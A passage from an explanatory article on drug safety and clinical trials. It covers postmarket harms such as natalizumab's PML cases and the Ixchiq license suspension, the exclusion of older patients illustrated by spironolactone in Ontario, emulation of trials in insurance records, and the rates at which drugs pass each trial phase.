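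Within weeks of approval, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported two cases to FDA. Both patients had taken natalizumab for more than two years in a long-term trial, along with another multiple sclerosis drug, interferon beta-1a, and one patient died. Biogen Idec suspended the drug on 28 February 2005. Investigators then found a third case, in a man with Crohn's disease who had died before the approval. His doctors had mistaken the infection for a brain tumor, and re-examined the tissue only after hearing about the other two cases.

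Three cases in a program of about 4,000 people, some of them on placebo, suggest a risk of very roughly 1 in 1,000. Two cases were enough to stop sales because PML was almost unknown in people with multiple sclerosis, whereas five cases of intussusception had not been enough to stop RotaShield.

Natalizumab returned in June 2006 through a restricted distribution program. Patients were to take it only if other treatments had failed or they could not tolerate them, and without other drugs that act on the immune system, according to FDA's *Natalizumab* (2006). When the first two cases of PML after the drug's return came to light in 2008, FDA still said the size of the risk was unknown but thought it was lower in people who took natalizumab alone, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA Updates the Information for Healthcare Professionals Sheet for Tysabri (natalizumab)* reports. Several hundred patients have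 developed PML since the drug's return.

### How often new harms emerge after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 (*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, 2017). By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had at least one later safety event. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and 59 safety communications. Half of the affected drugs had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval. Events were about twice as frequent for biological drugs, drugs with accelerated approval, and drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline.

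The newest count, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), is lower. FDA had taken such action on 130 of the 560 drugs it approved from 2001 through 2019, or 23%. The typical drug in both studies had been on the market for about 12 years, so shorter follow-up doesn't explain the gap. Later drugs may have done better. Within five years of approval, FDA had acted on 21% of the drugs approved before the 2007 law that expanded its safety powers took effect and 14% of those approved afterwards, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.06). Among the drugs on which it acted within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, which suggests that FDA now finds or announces problems sooner.

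These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 69% of 52 cancer drugs, but most were additions to the "warnings and precautions" part of the label. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, on drugs for rare diseases, also found label changes for 69%, but serious ones for only 14.5%. Removal from the market is much less common. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, count 78 drugs withdrawn in the United States since 1955, often for damage to the liver, heart or blood. A later warning doesn't always mean the trials missed a harm, because FDA sometimes strengthens a warning about one they had already found.

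### Watching a drug after approval

FDA and CDC first learn of most unexpected harms from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect a drug or vaccine. Anyone can report anything, so the system can pick up a harm that nobody thought to look for. But many cases go unreported, nobody knows how many, and publicity affects how many are reported. Iskander, Haber and colleagues note that by the end of 1999, VAERS held 112 reports of intussusception in children who had fallen ill before mid-August, compared with the 15 that CDC had in early July. Most of the additional cases evidently reached the system only after the warning.

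To measure a suspected risk, the FDA can use Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of people. Unlike spontaneous reports, Sentinel shows how many people took the drug and provides a comparison group. But the users weren't randomly assigned to take the drug, so they may be sicker or healthier than the people who didn't take it, and insurance records contain errors because they are written for billing.

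Researchers can sometimes avoid the first problem by comparing each patient with himself. For RotaTeq, they compared the days just after a dose with other days in the same infants' lives. This works well for a sudden illness soon after vaccination, but poorly for a disease that develops slowly, such as cancer.

Even a study of about half a million infants may find only a few cases of a rare harm. Sentinel's vaccine program found about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants after a first dose of RotaTeq, based on eight cases among about 500,000 infants. The CDC's network of health care organizations found no increase, based on four cases among 493,000. Glass and Parashar note that the confidence intervals overlap and conclude that the vaccine probably carries a small risk.

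A registry enrolls people who take a particular drug and follows them for years, so it suits delayed harms better than the other two. Natalizumab's distribution program works as a registry because every US patient must enroll. But most registries have no comparison group. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 follow-up studies that South Korea had required. The share of patients with an adverse event was 8.5% in one study and 40% in another, and without control patients nobody could tell how much of that the drugs had caused. A comparison group matters a great deal for heart attacks but little for PML, because almost any case of PML in a multiple sclerosis patient points to the drug.

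FDA can also require the manufacturer to run further studies. It attached at least one such requirement to 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 through 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

### Should trials be larger?

The best argument for larger trials is that surveillance is worst at detecting small increases in common diseases, which may do the most damage. Spontaneous reports usually miss them, because people rarely report an ordinary heart attack in a 70-year-old as a side effect. Insurance records can easily mislead, because a 5% increase in risk from a drug is smaller than many of the existing differences in risk between people who take it and people who don't. A large randomized trial avoids both problems, and doctors closely monitor its participants, who have agreed to take the risk.

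The main objections to larger trials are cost and delay. To detect a doubling of an illness that affects 1 person in 1,000, the sponsor of the heart drug would have to enroll about 47,000 people instead of 6,420. At a hypothetical $10,000 per person, that adds about $400 million, well over twice Prasad and Makary's highest estimate for a pivotal trial. Some companies would drop the drug, and for many diseases there aren't 47,000 patients to enroll. Because Merck chose a flexible design, it also could not know in advance when its trial would end or what it would cost, and in the meantime it had to decide whether to build factories.

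Waiting for trial results also harms patients. During Merck's four-year trial, about 50,000 American children were still hospitalized with rotavirus every year. After vaccination resumed in 2006, hospital admissions and emergency visits for rotavirus fell by more than 80% among immunized children.

The exceptions in the ICH guideline seem a sensible guide to when the extra years are worth it. Merck had a specific harm to look for and was going to give its vaccine to millions of healthy babies, so a very large trial made sense. For a drug against a deadly cancer, a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would rarely change a patient's decision to take it, and a delay of several years would lead to more deaths.

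How much risk is acceptable also depends on what happens without the product. Glass and Parashar cite an estimate that vaccinating a year's worth of American babies with the newer vaccines prevents about 53,000 hospital stays and causes 45 to 213 cases of intussusception. RotaShield would have caused roughly 450 to 900 cases in the same 4.5 million babies. CDC's advisers thought that was too many, partly because American parents could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus by giving their children fluids by mouth. In countries where rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, even RotaShield might well have prevented many more deaths than it caused.

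## Who takes part in trials and whether the results carry over

Every trial protocol sets criteria for who may join. These criteria often exclude people who will take the drug in large numbers once it is on sale, so results that are accurate for the participants may not hold for many later patients.

### Who is left out

Investigators have sensible reasons for most exclusions. People with failing kidneys may clear a new drug slowly, letting it build up to dangerous levels in the blood. If someone already takes eight other medicines, it is hard to tell whether the new drug caused a new symptom. Illnesses and prescriptions become more common with age, so these rules exclude many older people even if the protocol sets no age limit.

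FDA researchers examined 166 trials supporting drug applications from 2010 to 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New drug trials underrepresented older adults, FDA study finds*. Trials for type 2 diabetes and the most common kind of lung cancer had too few people aged 75 and over. Trials for heart failure, osteoporosis, insomnia and stroke prevention in people with an irregular heartbeat had too few people aged 80 and over.

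Most trials also turn away pregnant women, to protect the fetus and the sponsor from harm and lawsuits respectively. In 1977 FDA went further and discouraged women of childbearing age from taking part, which left sex differences in heart disease largely unstudied, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. FDA dropped that policy in 1993. Pregnant women still fall ill, so the first to take a new drug usually do so outside any trial, where nobody systematically records what happens to them or their babies.

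Other people are eligible but live too far from a trial site or can't take a day off work every few weeks for a hospital visit. IntuitionLabs, a vendor to the drug industry, reports that 70% of US counties had no active cancer trial in 2022. The share of patients without a trial nearby is probably smaller, because many of those counties have few residents.

### What the FDA's figures show

Each year the FDA reports who took part in the pivotal trials behind its new drug approvals. The *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025* covers 46 drugs and about 26,000 participants, down from 50 drugs and about 31,000 participants a year earlier. The mix of participants varies widely between drugs.

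| Drug and condition | Participants | Aged 65 or over | Black | In the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerochol, high cholesterol | 2,322 | 45% | 16% | 22% |
| Jascayd, scarring of the lungs | 1,322 | 79% | 0% | 16% |
| Journavx, acute pain | 2,447 | 5% | 24% | 100% |
| Datroway, breast cancer | 732 | 22% | 2% | 8% |
| Anzupgo, hand eczema | 959 | 8% | 1% | 0% |

For 28 of the 46 drugs, fewer than a quarter of the trial participants were in the United States. The pivotal trials of five new lung cancer drugs enrolled a total of 666 people, of whom roughly 40 were in the United States and fewer than a dozen were Black.

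A trial whose participants are mostly of one race can still represent the people who have the disease. In the trials of a drug for one cancer of the nose and throat, 98% of participants were Asian, but that cancer is far more common in southern China than in most other places. FDA recommends comparing participants with the Americans who have the disease, which its report does not do. Medical Xpress' *FDA drug trials exclude a widening slice of Americans, research reveals* (2025) describes a study which found that only 6% of the trials used for US approvals matched the country's racial and ethnic makeup. That is the wrong comparison for many diseases, because some groups get them more often than others, but the study also found that underrepresentation of Black and Hispanic people was increasing.

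The FDA's tables put everyone over 65 into one group, so a trial full of 66-year-olds looks the same as one full of 85-year-olds. They also don't show how many participants had kidney disease or took other medicines. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Drug Center ‘Snapshots’ Show Progress*, people in the field agree that these complex subgroups need more attention.

### True of the participants, true of others

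A trial has internal validity if its result is true of the people in it, and external validity if the result is also true of other people. Randomization and blinding protect internal validity. Randomization doesn't help with external validity, because it only assigns treatments to people who have already joined the trial.

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by 2 percentage points in younger people and does nothing for older ones. The average benefit in any group is

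(share of young × benefit in the young) + (share of old × benefit in the old)

If 80% of a trial's participants are young, the average benefit in the trial will be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 points. If only 40% of the patients who later take the drug are young, their average benefit will be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 points. Doctors would then have to treat 125 people to prevent one heart attack, rather than the 63 estimated from the trial. The 1.6-point average is still correct for the trial's participants.

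Statisticians can reweight a trial's results in this way if they know the benefit in each group, but often they don't know it. In the heart trial from earlier sections, with 3,210 people per arm, a 20% share of older people would mean 642 per arm. The 95% confidence interval for their benefit would extend about 3.3 percentage points in either direction, so the trial couldn't distinguish a drug that did nothing for them from one that helped them as much as younger people. If the trial enrolled nobody over 80, statisticians would have no results for that group to reweight.

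Leaving people out of a trial can also make a drug look less useful than it is. If a drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks whatever a person's starting risk, it lowers a 10% risk by 2 percentage points and a 20% risk by 4. Older people usually have a higher risk, so they could benefit more than the trial's average participant, provided the side effects are no worse for them.

### Spironolactone in Ontario

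Spironolactone is a cheap pill that makes the kidneys retain potassium. Too much potassium in the blood, called hyperkalemia, can stop the heart. Most patients with heart failure also take an ACE inhibitor, a drug that relaxes blood vessels but raises potassium too, so taking both increases the risk of hyperkalemia.

The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested the combination in 1,663 patients with severe heart failure. After an average of two years, 46% of patients on placebo had died, compared with 35% on spironolactone, according to *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (1999). Serious hyperkalemia was rare. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports 14 cases on the drug and 10 on placebo.

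According to Pfizer's drug label, the trial excluded people whose blood potassium was above 5.0 or whose creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, was above 2.5 mg/dL. Staff tested participants' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that.

For *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), David Juurlink and colleagues linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. They looked at patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been hospitalized for heart failure.

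| Per 1,000 of these patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed spironolactone | 34 | 149 |
| Admitted to the hospital with hyperkalemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Died in connection with hyperkalemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Prescriptions jumped as soon as RALES was published. The researchers estimated that in 2001 there were 560 more hospital admissions for hyperkalemia and 73 more hospital deaths than expected. If all the extra admissions came from the 115 extra patients per 1,000 who were taking the drug, very roughly one in 13 of them were admitted with hyperkalemia. In RALES, about one in 59 patients on the drug had a serious case in two years.

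*Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients* (Ko, Juurlink and colleagues, 2006) compared 9,165 Ontario patients with those in the RALES trial. Their average age was 75, compared with 65 in the trial, and half were women, compared with 27%. Of the 1,502 who left the hospital with a prescription for spironolactone, 18% had already had high potassium during their stay, and 23% were also taking potassium supplements. Only 8% had creatinine above the trial's limit, but about 17% had severe kidney disease or kidney failure by an estimate of how well their kidneys filtered. Muscle produces creatinine, so a frail person's level can look acceptable even when the kidneys are badly damaged. A doctor who followed the trial's creatinine limit could therefore still have prescribed the drug to such a patient.

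*Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites a US study in which 31% of patients taking spironolactone did not meet the RALES criteria, and attributes much of the harm to misuse. This is fair, but doctors in busy clinics will usually be less strict than trial staff, and the trial couldn't show how much that would matter. *Spironolactone Therapy for Patients with Heart Failure* (Giordano, 2006) notes that US use of the drug rose more than sevenfold after RALES.

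It is harder to say whether the benefit carried over. Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths or readmissions for heart failure. But even if the additional 115 patients per 1,000 had all gained as much as the RALES patients did, only about 13 fewer people per 1,000 would have died over two years. Several hundred per 1,000 would have died in that time anyway, so the study could easily have missed such a small drop. Researchers at the University of Dundee, who linked prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital records in Scotland, called their results reassuring and concluded that patients outside trials can benefit from the drug.

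### Ixchiq

Ixchiq, made by the French company Valneva, is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe joint pain. It contains a live but weakened virus. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2023 for adults of any age at increased risk of exposure (FDA, 2025). The trial behind the approval enrolled generally healthy adults and measured their antibodies, not whether they caught the disease.

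In 2025 the French island of La Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, ran a large vaccination campaign during a chikungunya outbreak. Older people with other illnesses had priority, since the disease is most dangerous to them. Reports of hospitalizations and a death among elderly people followed. By May the FDA had received 17 reports worldwide of serious adverse events in people aged 62 to 89, two of whom had died, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

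On 9 May 2025, the FDA recommended pausing use of the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq in people aged 60 and over (CIDRAP, *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*). It lifted the pause on 6 August, after Valneva changed the label, then suspended the license on 22 August, after four more reports of chikungunya-like illness from outside the United States (E&E News, *FDA pulls license for chikungunya shot as safety reports mount*). By then there had been 21 hospitalizations and three deaths, mostly in older adults with chronic conditions, and tests had found the vaccine virus in the spinal fluid of one person who died of a brain infection (Epocrates, *FDA suspends Ixchiq license over safety risks*, 2025).

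Doctors in Ontario often gave spironolactone to people who would not have qualified for the RALES trial. The US license for the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq itself covered older and chronically ill adults from the start, although the trial provided little evidence about people in poor health. Even with 400 older people on the vaccine, a trial would have had only a one-in-three chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000 of them. Spontaneous reports of reactions can't show how common those reactions were.

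### When results do carry over

Trial results often hold up well in ordinary care, at least for patients who could have joined the trials. The main evidence is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project led from Harvard Medical School that tried to copy 32 drug trials using US insurance records. Two of the trials were still running, so the researchers had to predict their results. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the findings.

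For each trial, the researchers found people in the records who met the trial's entry criteria and had just started one of the two treatments. They matched people on the first treatment with people on the second who had been about equally likely to get the first, based on more than 100 characteristics. They registered each plan publicly before comparing outcomes.

For the diabetes drug liraglutide, the matching brought the result from insurance records much closer to the trial result. In the trial, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease was 13% lower on the drug than on placebo. In the insurance records, it was 43% lower before matching and 18% lower afterwards.

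Across all the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. An inhaler trial shows how a copy can fail. The inhaler reduced flare-ups of lung disease by 15% in the trial, but in the records its users had 13% more. Unlike patients in ordinary care, participants had to stop their usual treatment when they entered the trial, and stopping can itself bring on flare-ups.

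The 0.93 correlation is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose trials that insurance records could plausibly reproduce and defined a close copy after the project began. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 106 such comparisons, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE, and found a correlation of 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest copies. Cancer registries have done less well, and analyses that used them to copy 141 trials matched the trials' survival results 56% to 70% of the time.

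RCT-DUPLICATE gives some reason to think that trial results carry over to ordinary care, where patients often stop taking their pills and get no reminder calls. The results may also carry over to older patients. For one trial of a treatment for blood clots in the legs, the patients in the records were about 15 years older than the participants, yet the drug's estimated effect was similar (a 25% reduction in new clots, compared with 32% in the trial). But the researchers applied the trials' eligibility rules, so the project can't show whether the drugs work in people the trials excluded. A faithful copy of RALES, for example, would leave out the Ontario patients whose creatinine or potassium was above the trial's limits.

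The comparisons are also between relative effects. Heart attacks and other outcomes were mostly rarer in the insurance records than in the trials, perhaps partly because the records miss some. If these outcomes really are rarer, the same relative reduction in risk prevents fewer of them.

Wang, Tang and colleagues describe an approach in which researchers first check that their records reproduce a trial's result, then apply the same method to people the trial left out, such as pregnant women or patients with several illnesses. This is much better than guessing, but reproducing the trial's result doesn't guarantee accurate results for the people it left out, since the records may not show why doctors gave or refused the drug to very frail patients.

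### Diversity plans

In 2022 Congress required sponsors of pivotal trials to give FDA a diversity action plan (DLA Piper, 2025). The plan sets enrollment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, gives the reasons for them and describes how the sponsor will meet them. FDA can waive the requirement (RAPS). The requirement applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after FDA publishes final guidance (Goodwin, 2024).

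In June 2024, FDA published the draft guidance *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations*. *FDA diversity-in-trials rules evaporate after 'strident' Trump EO* (Osborne, 2025) reports that FDA took the draft off its website in January 2025, after President Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programs. The fullest account of later events is *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), by DecenTrialz, a vendor to the trial industry. It says that work on the guidance resumed under a court order, that FDA missed the legal deadline for finishing it, and that a different final guidance, without the word "diversity" in its title, has in effect replaced it. If so, the statute still stands, but the 180 days have probably not begun and sponsors don't yet have to file plans. Sponsors had already submitted hundreds of plans voluntarily.

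Supporters of a mandatory plan can point out that FDA spent more than a decade encouraging diversity through guidance and workshops, yet the representation of Black and Hispanic people has been getting worse. With a plan, the sponsor also has to think about enrollment before it chooses its hospitals, when making changes costs least. NIH (2026), the main US funder of medical research, argues that representative studies produce stronger evidence.

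That argument is weaker if the aim is to learn whether a drug works differently in a particular group. If 14% of the people in the heart trial were Black, about the same as in the US population, the trial would have about 450 Black participants per arm, and the confidence interval for their benefit would extend almost 4 percentage points either way. Sponsors would need to enroll far more people from the group than a proportional share. Race is also a crude stand-in for what usually changes a drug's effect, such as kidney function, genes or other medicines. A sponsor could meet every racial goal by enrolling only healthy 50-year-olds. Sponsors may also miss their goals, because a plan doesn't oblige anyone to enroll.

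Proportional enrollment is still useful because it can reveal a large difference in side effects between groups and gives people in each group a fair chance to join. But a requirement focused on age, kidney function and other illnesses would probably prevent more harm than one focused on race. FDA's draft mentioned other illnesses and pregnancy only as additional factors to consider.

### Broader and simpler trials

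Sponsors could also drop exclusions that don't protect anyone. The FDA urged them to do this in nonbinding guidance in 2020, according to the National Academies. A broad trial can still randomize patients, but it enrolls nearly anyone a doctor would treat and collects only a few outcomes, often from medical records.

Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments in 2020 on a broad range of patients in ordinary hospitals. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given the steroid dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those given usual care. Among patients who didn't need oxygen, 18% died with the drug and 14% without it. That difference could have been chance, but it gave doctors no reason to use the drug for these patients. A trial that enrolled only the sickest patients would have shown the benefit but not whether it extended to patients who were less ill.

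Such trials are somewhat less precise. Patients in ordinary care skip more doses and drop out more often, so the trial needs more people. Records can also miss side effects that a trained nurse would have asked about. Some exclusions are still necessary. For example, spironolactone can raise potassium, so nobody should give it to a patient whose potassium is already dangerously high. A sponsor may also worry that deaths among frail participants will be mistaken for side effects, though such deaths would occur in the control arm as well.

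For a drug like spironolactone, it would be sensible to follow the strict trial with a broader one, in which patients are older, have worse kidney function and get only the blood tests that ordinary clinics manage. That second trial would have measured the risk of hyperkalemia before thousands of patients in Ontario took the drug.

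## How often drugs pass each phase and what early results predict

Most drugs that enter human testing never succeed in a large trial. Analysts measure the losses with transition rates, the share of projects in one phase that go on to the next. A project passes a phase when its sponsor starts the next one, so a drug with good results counts as a failure if the company runs out of money before then.

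The most widely cited rates come from a 2021 report by BIO, the main trade group of the US biotechnology industry. From 2011 to 2020, 52.0% of projects passed Phase I, 28.9% passed Phase II, 57.8% passed Phase III, and regulators approved 90.6% of the applications that followed. Multiplying the four rates gives a 7.9% chance of approval from the start of Phase I, or about one project in 13. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) updated the figures for 2014 to 2023 from the same database, which Chancellor's employer, Citeline, sells. The four rates were 47.3%, 28.0%, 55.0% and 91.8%, which multiply to 6.7%.

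The table adds two earlier analyses of that database. It combines Phase III with the regulator's review.

| Years | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III and review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 64.5% | 32.4% | 50.0% | 10.4% |
| 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 9.6% |
| 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 52.4% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 6.7% |

Most of the decline comes from Phase I. Chancellor attributes this to companies increasingly enrolling patients in Phase I and looking for early signs of benefit, so they drop weak drugs sooner. That alone should raise pass rates in Phases II and III, but those rates had also fallen in his most recent three-year window. Companies are probably also attempting harder diseases, and many are crowding into cancer, where a drug that works may still be no better than its rivals.

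### Why another count gives 13.8%

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found that 13.8% of projects reached approval between 2000 and 2015. The usual method gave 6.9% on the same data because it handles gaps in the records differently.

Suppose 100 projects enter Phase II and 35 go on to Phase III, but the database has no record of the Phase II trials for 10 of those 35. The usual method leaves those 10 out, which gives 25 passes out of 90, or 28%. Wong and colleagues assume that a drug in Phase III must have passed Phase II, so they fill in the missing trials and get 35 out of 100, or 35%. Their method also counts the few drugs that skipped Phase II, such as Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, as having passed it.

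Sponsors often drop a drug without announcing it. Wong and colleagues therefore count a project as failed if nothing has followed within 360 days of a Phase I trial, 540 days of Phase II or 900 days of Phase III. This rule lowers the estimated success rate when a sponsor is merely slow.

They also leave projects that are still running out of the overall rate. Many of these have already passed a phase or two, while projects that failed quickly are counted, so 13.8% may be too low. Multiplying their separate phase rates (66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0%) gives about 23%, but their Phase II rate is nearly twice anyone else's and depends on how many missing trials they filled in, so 23% isn't clearly a better estimate.

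All the figures so far count pairs of a drug and a disease, so a drug tested in five cancers and approved for one counts as one success in five. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's lead disease, the success rate rose to 21.6%. Cancer lowered the rate for all pairs, because it accounted for 42% of their projects and only 3.4% of those succeeded. Without cancer, the rate for all pairs was 20.9%.

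A sponsor deciding whether to test a drug in one more disease needs the success rate for drug-disease pairs, which the evidence suggests is somewhere between 1 in 15 and 1 in 7. The success rate for individual drugs is higher, and it is the right one for estimating how often a new molecule ends up helping anyone.

### Newer figures and differences between diseases

The newest series comes from IQVIA, a company that sells health data and runs trials. IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* (April 2025) reported that productivity rose in 2024 because more drugs succeeded in Phase III. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that this productivity gain did not last. Trials took longer in 2025, and the gaps between them grew by three months. Success rates did not change from 2024, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s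 Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. The long decline may therefore have paused, though two years are too few to tell.

The average for all drugs is a poor guide to any one disease. In Chancellor's figures, the chance of approval from Phase I is 19.1% for blood disorders, 14.8% for metabolic diseases, 5.3% for neurology, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for lung diseases. Some of the ranking depends on the method. Heart drugs do slightly worse than average in his data (6.0%) but much better than average in Wong and colleagues' (25.5%). Cancer is near the bottom in both. Vaccines against infections did best in Wong and colleagues' data, at 33.4%. *Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns* found that 35.8% of 1,618 vaccine trials from 2012 to 2022 led to the next stage, but that is the rate for advancing one stage, not for reaching approval.

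### Why Phase II stops the most drugs

Most drugs that were safe in animals are tolerable in people at some dose, so they can pass Phase I. In Phase II they also have to affect the disease. Many fail because the theory behind them is wrong, as it was for the heart-rhythm drugs, so the weakest candidates are gone by Phase III.

In *Need for NAMs* (2026), Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues reviewed 17 publications on why drugs fail in human trials. On average, about 77% of failures had a biological cause, mainly lack of effect or harm, and 23.5% had a commercial, strategic or undisclosed one. Richard Harrison's 2016 count separates lack of effect from harm for failures in Phase II and later from 2013 to 2015. Of the 174 failures with a stated reason, 52% were for lack of effect and 24% for safety. Most of the rest were strategic or commercial decisions. Companies report these reasons themselves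 and may describe a disappointing result as "strategic", so the true share for lack of effect is probably higher.

### A simple screening model

Phase II can reject most drugs and still leave many to fail in Phase III. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase II and 20 of them work. If Phase II trials have 80% power and a 10% chance of passing a useless drug, they pass 16 drugs that work and 8 that don't. If Phase III trials have 90% power and the usual 2.5% chance of a false success, about 9 of those 24 drugs fail.

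| | Drugs that work | Drugs that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Phase II | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Pass Phase II | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Pass Phase III | 14.4 | 0.2 | 14.6 |

So 24% pass Phase II and 61% of those pass Phase III, close to the observed rates of 28% and 55 to 58%. A good Phase II result raises the chance that a drug works from 20% to 67%, so one in three drugs that enter the expensive Phase III trial still does not work.

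The pass rate in Phase III depends heavily on the share of drugs entering Phase II that work. If only 10 of the 100 drugs work, 17 pass Phase II and 44% of those pass Phase III. If 40 work, 38 pass Phase II and 76% of those pass Phase III. Two diseases with equally well-run trials can therefore have very different pass rates, and a low pass rate in Phase III does not by itself mean that Phase II was badly run.

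Sponsors could make Phase II stricter. Halving the false positive rate to 5% at the same power would raise the Phase III pass rate to about 73%, but each Phase II trial would need about 37% more patients. If the trials stayed the same size, their power would fall to about 68%, and two more of the 20 working drugs would fail.

The close match to the observed rates is partly luck. Quite different assumptions give nearly the same result. If 30 drugs worked and Phase II had only 60% power, 25 drugs would pass it and about two-thirds of those would pass Phase III. The model also leaves out drugs that work but cause too much harm, and companies that change their minds.

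Real drugs also vary in how well they work, rather than simply working or not. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* treats a drug's effect as a range of possible values, and each decision to continue changes the mix of drugs that reach the next phase. Small trials that succeed also tend to exaggerate effects, so a Phase III trial planned from their results can be too small. If the real power in Phase III were 60% instead of 90%, only 41% of the drugs in the model's Phase III would pass.

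### When Phase III contradicts Phase II

FDA's *22 Case Studies*, published in January 2017, describes 22 cases in which Phase III trials did not confirm promising Phase II results. Effectiveness failed to hold up in 14 cases, safety in one and both in seven.

The cancer drug iniparib is one of the 14. Its Phase II trial randomly assigned 123 women with triple-negative breast cancer, a form with few treatments, to chemotherapy with or without iniparib. Median survival was 12.3 months with the drug and 7.7 without it. The Phase III trial repeated the comparison in 519 women, and median survival was 11.8 months with iniparib and 11.1 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The first trial was small and unblinded, and survival wasn't its primary endpoint. Developers also thought iniparib blocked PARP, an enzyme that repairs DNA, but later laboratory work showed that it barely does.

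Pfizer's torcetrapib is one of the seven. It raises HDL, or "good" cholesterol, and people with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. In eight-week Phase II trials, it raised HDL by up to about 55%. Pfizer then gave it or a placebo to about 15,000 people at high risk, all of whom also took a statin. HDL rose by 72%, but 93 people on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 on placebo, and Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006. The drug had also raised blood pressure by about 5 mmHg. There was roughly one extra death per 220 people treated. In an eight-week trial of 160 people, you would expect less than one death in total, so Phase II could not have revealed the extra deaths.

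Two of the 22 products were devices. One, the Exhale stent for emphysema, did not improve lung function or symptoms in Phase III, according to FDAnews' *FDA Cites 22 Failed Trials, Makes the Case for Phase III*.

FDA picked these cases to make a point. BioPharma Dive noted that the agency published them when several critics of its approval standards were reportedly candidates to lead it. *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and 3 Results Diverge* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the cases go back to 1999 and that FDA did not try to explain why each result changed. The cases show that a convincing Phase II result can be wrong, but the transition rates are a better guide to how often this happens.

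Nobody can compile a list of drugs that failed Phase II but would have passed Phase III, because sponsors almost never run a Phase III trial after a Phase II failure. In the model, four of the 20 working drugs are lost because they fail Phase II.

### Choosing better targets and patients

The surest way to improve pass rates is to start with more drugs that work. Human genetics can help identify them, because chance largely decides which gene variants a child inherits, much as a trial assigns patients to treatments at random. People who inherit an inactive copy of the gene PCSK9 have low LDL cholesterol and few heart attacks all their lives. That was good evidence, before any trial, that a drug blocking the PCSK9 protein would help, and such drugs do prevent heart attacks.

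Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drug projects were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market if genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident that they had found the right gene, as one would expect if the genetic link explained the difference. But projects were not randomly assigned to have genetic evidence or not, and companies with such evidence may also be better at drug development in other ways.

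Genetic support does not make success likely. If a tenth of projects had it and the average success rate were 6.7%, supported projects would succeed about 15% of the time and the others about 6%. The gain matters most to a company or a funder with many projects. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* estimates that about 2% of drug targets that enter preclinical development end in a licensed drug. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, a funder would then need N projects such that

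1 − (1 − 0.02)^N = 0.9

which gives 114. If genetics raised the 2% by the same factor of 2.6, about 43 projects would be enough.

The formula assumes that the projects are independent, but they often aren't. Companies started 1,120 programs for Alzheimer's disease between 1995 and 2014, but many of them relied on the same theory, so they tended to fail together.

Choosing the right patients also seems to help. Wong and colleagues found an overall success rate of 10.3% for projects that used a biomarker, such as a mutation in the tumor, to select patients, compared with 5.5% for the rest. In cancer, the rates were 10.7% and 1.6%. The advantage disappeared when they also counted trials that were only evaluating a new biomarker. Biomarkers probably help much more when researchers already understand why some patients respond than when they are still trying to find out.

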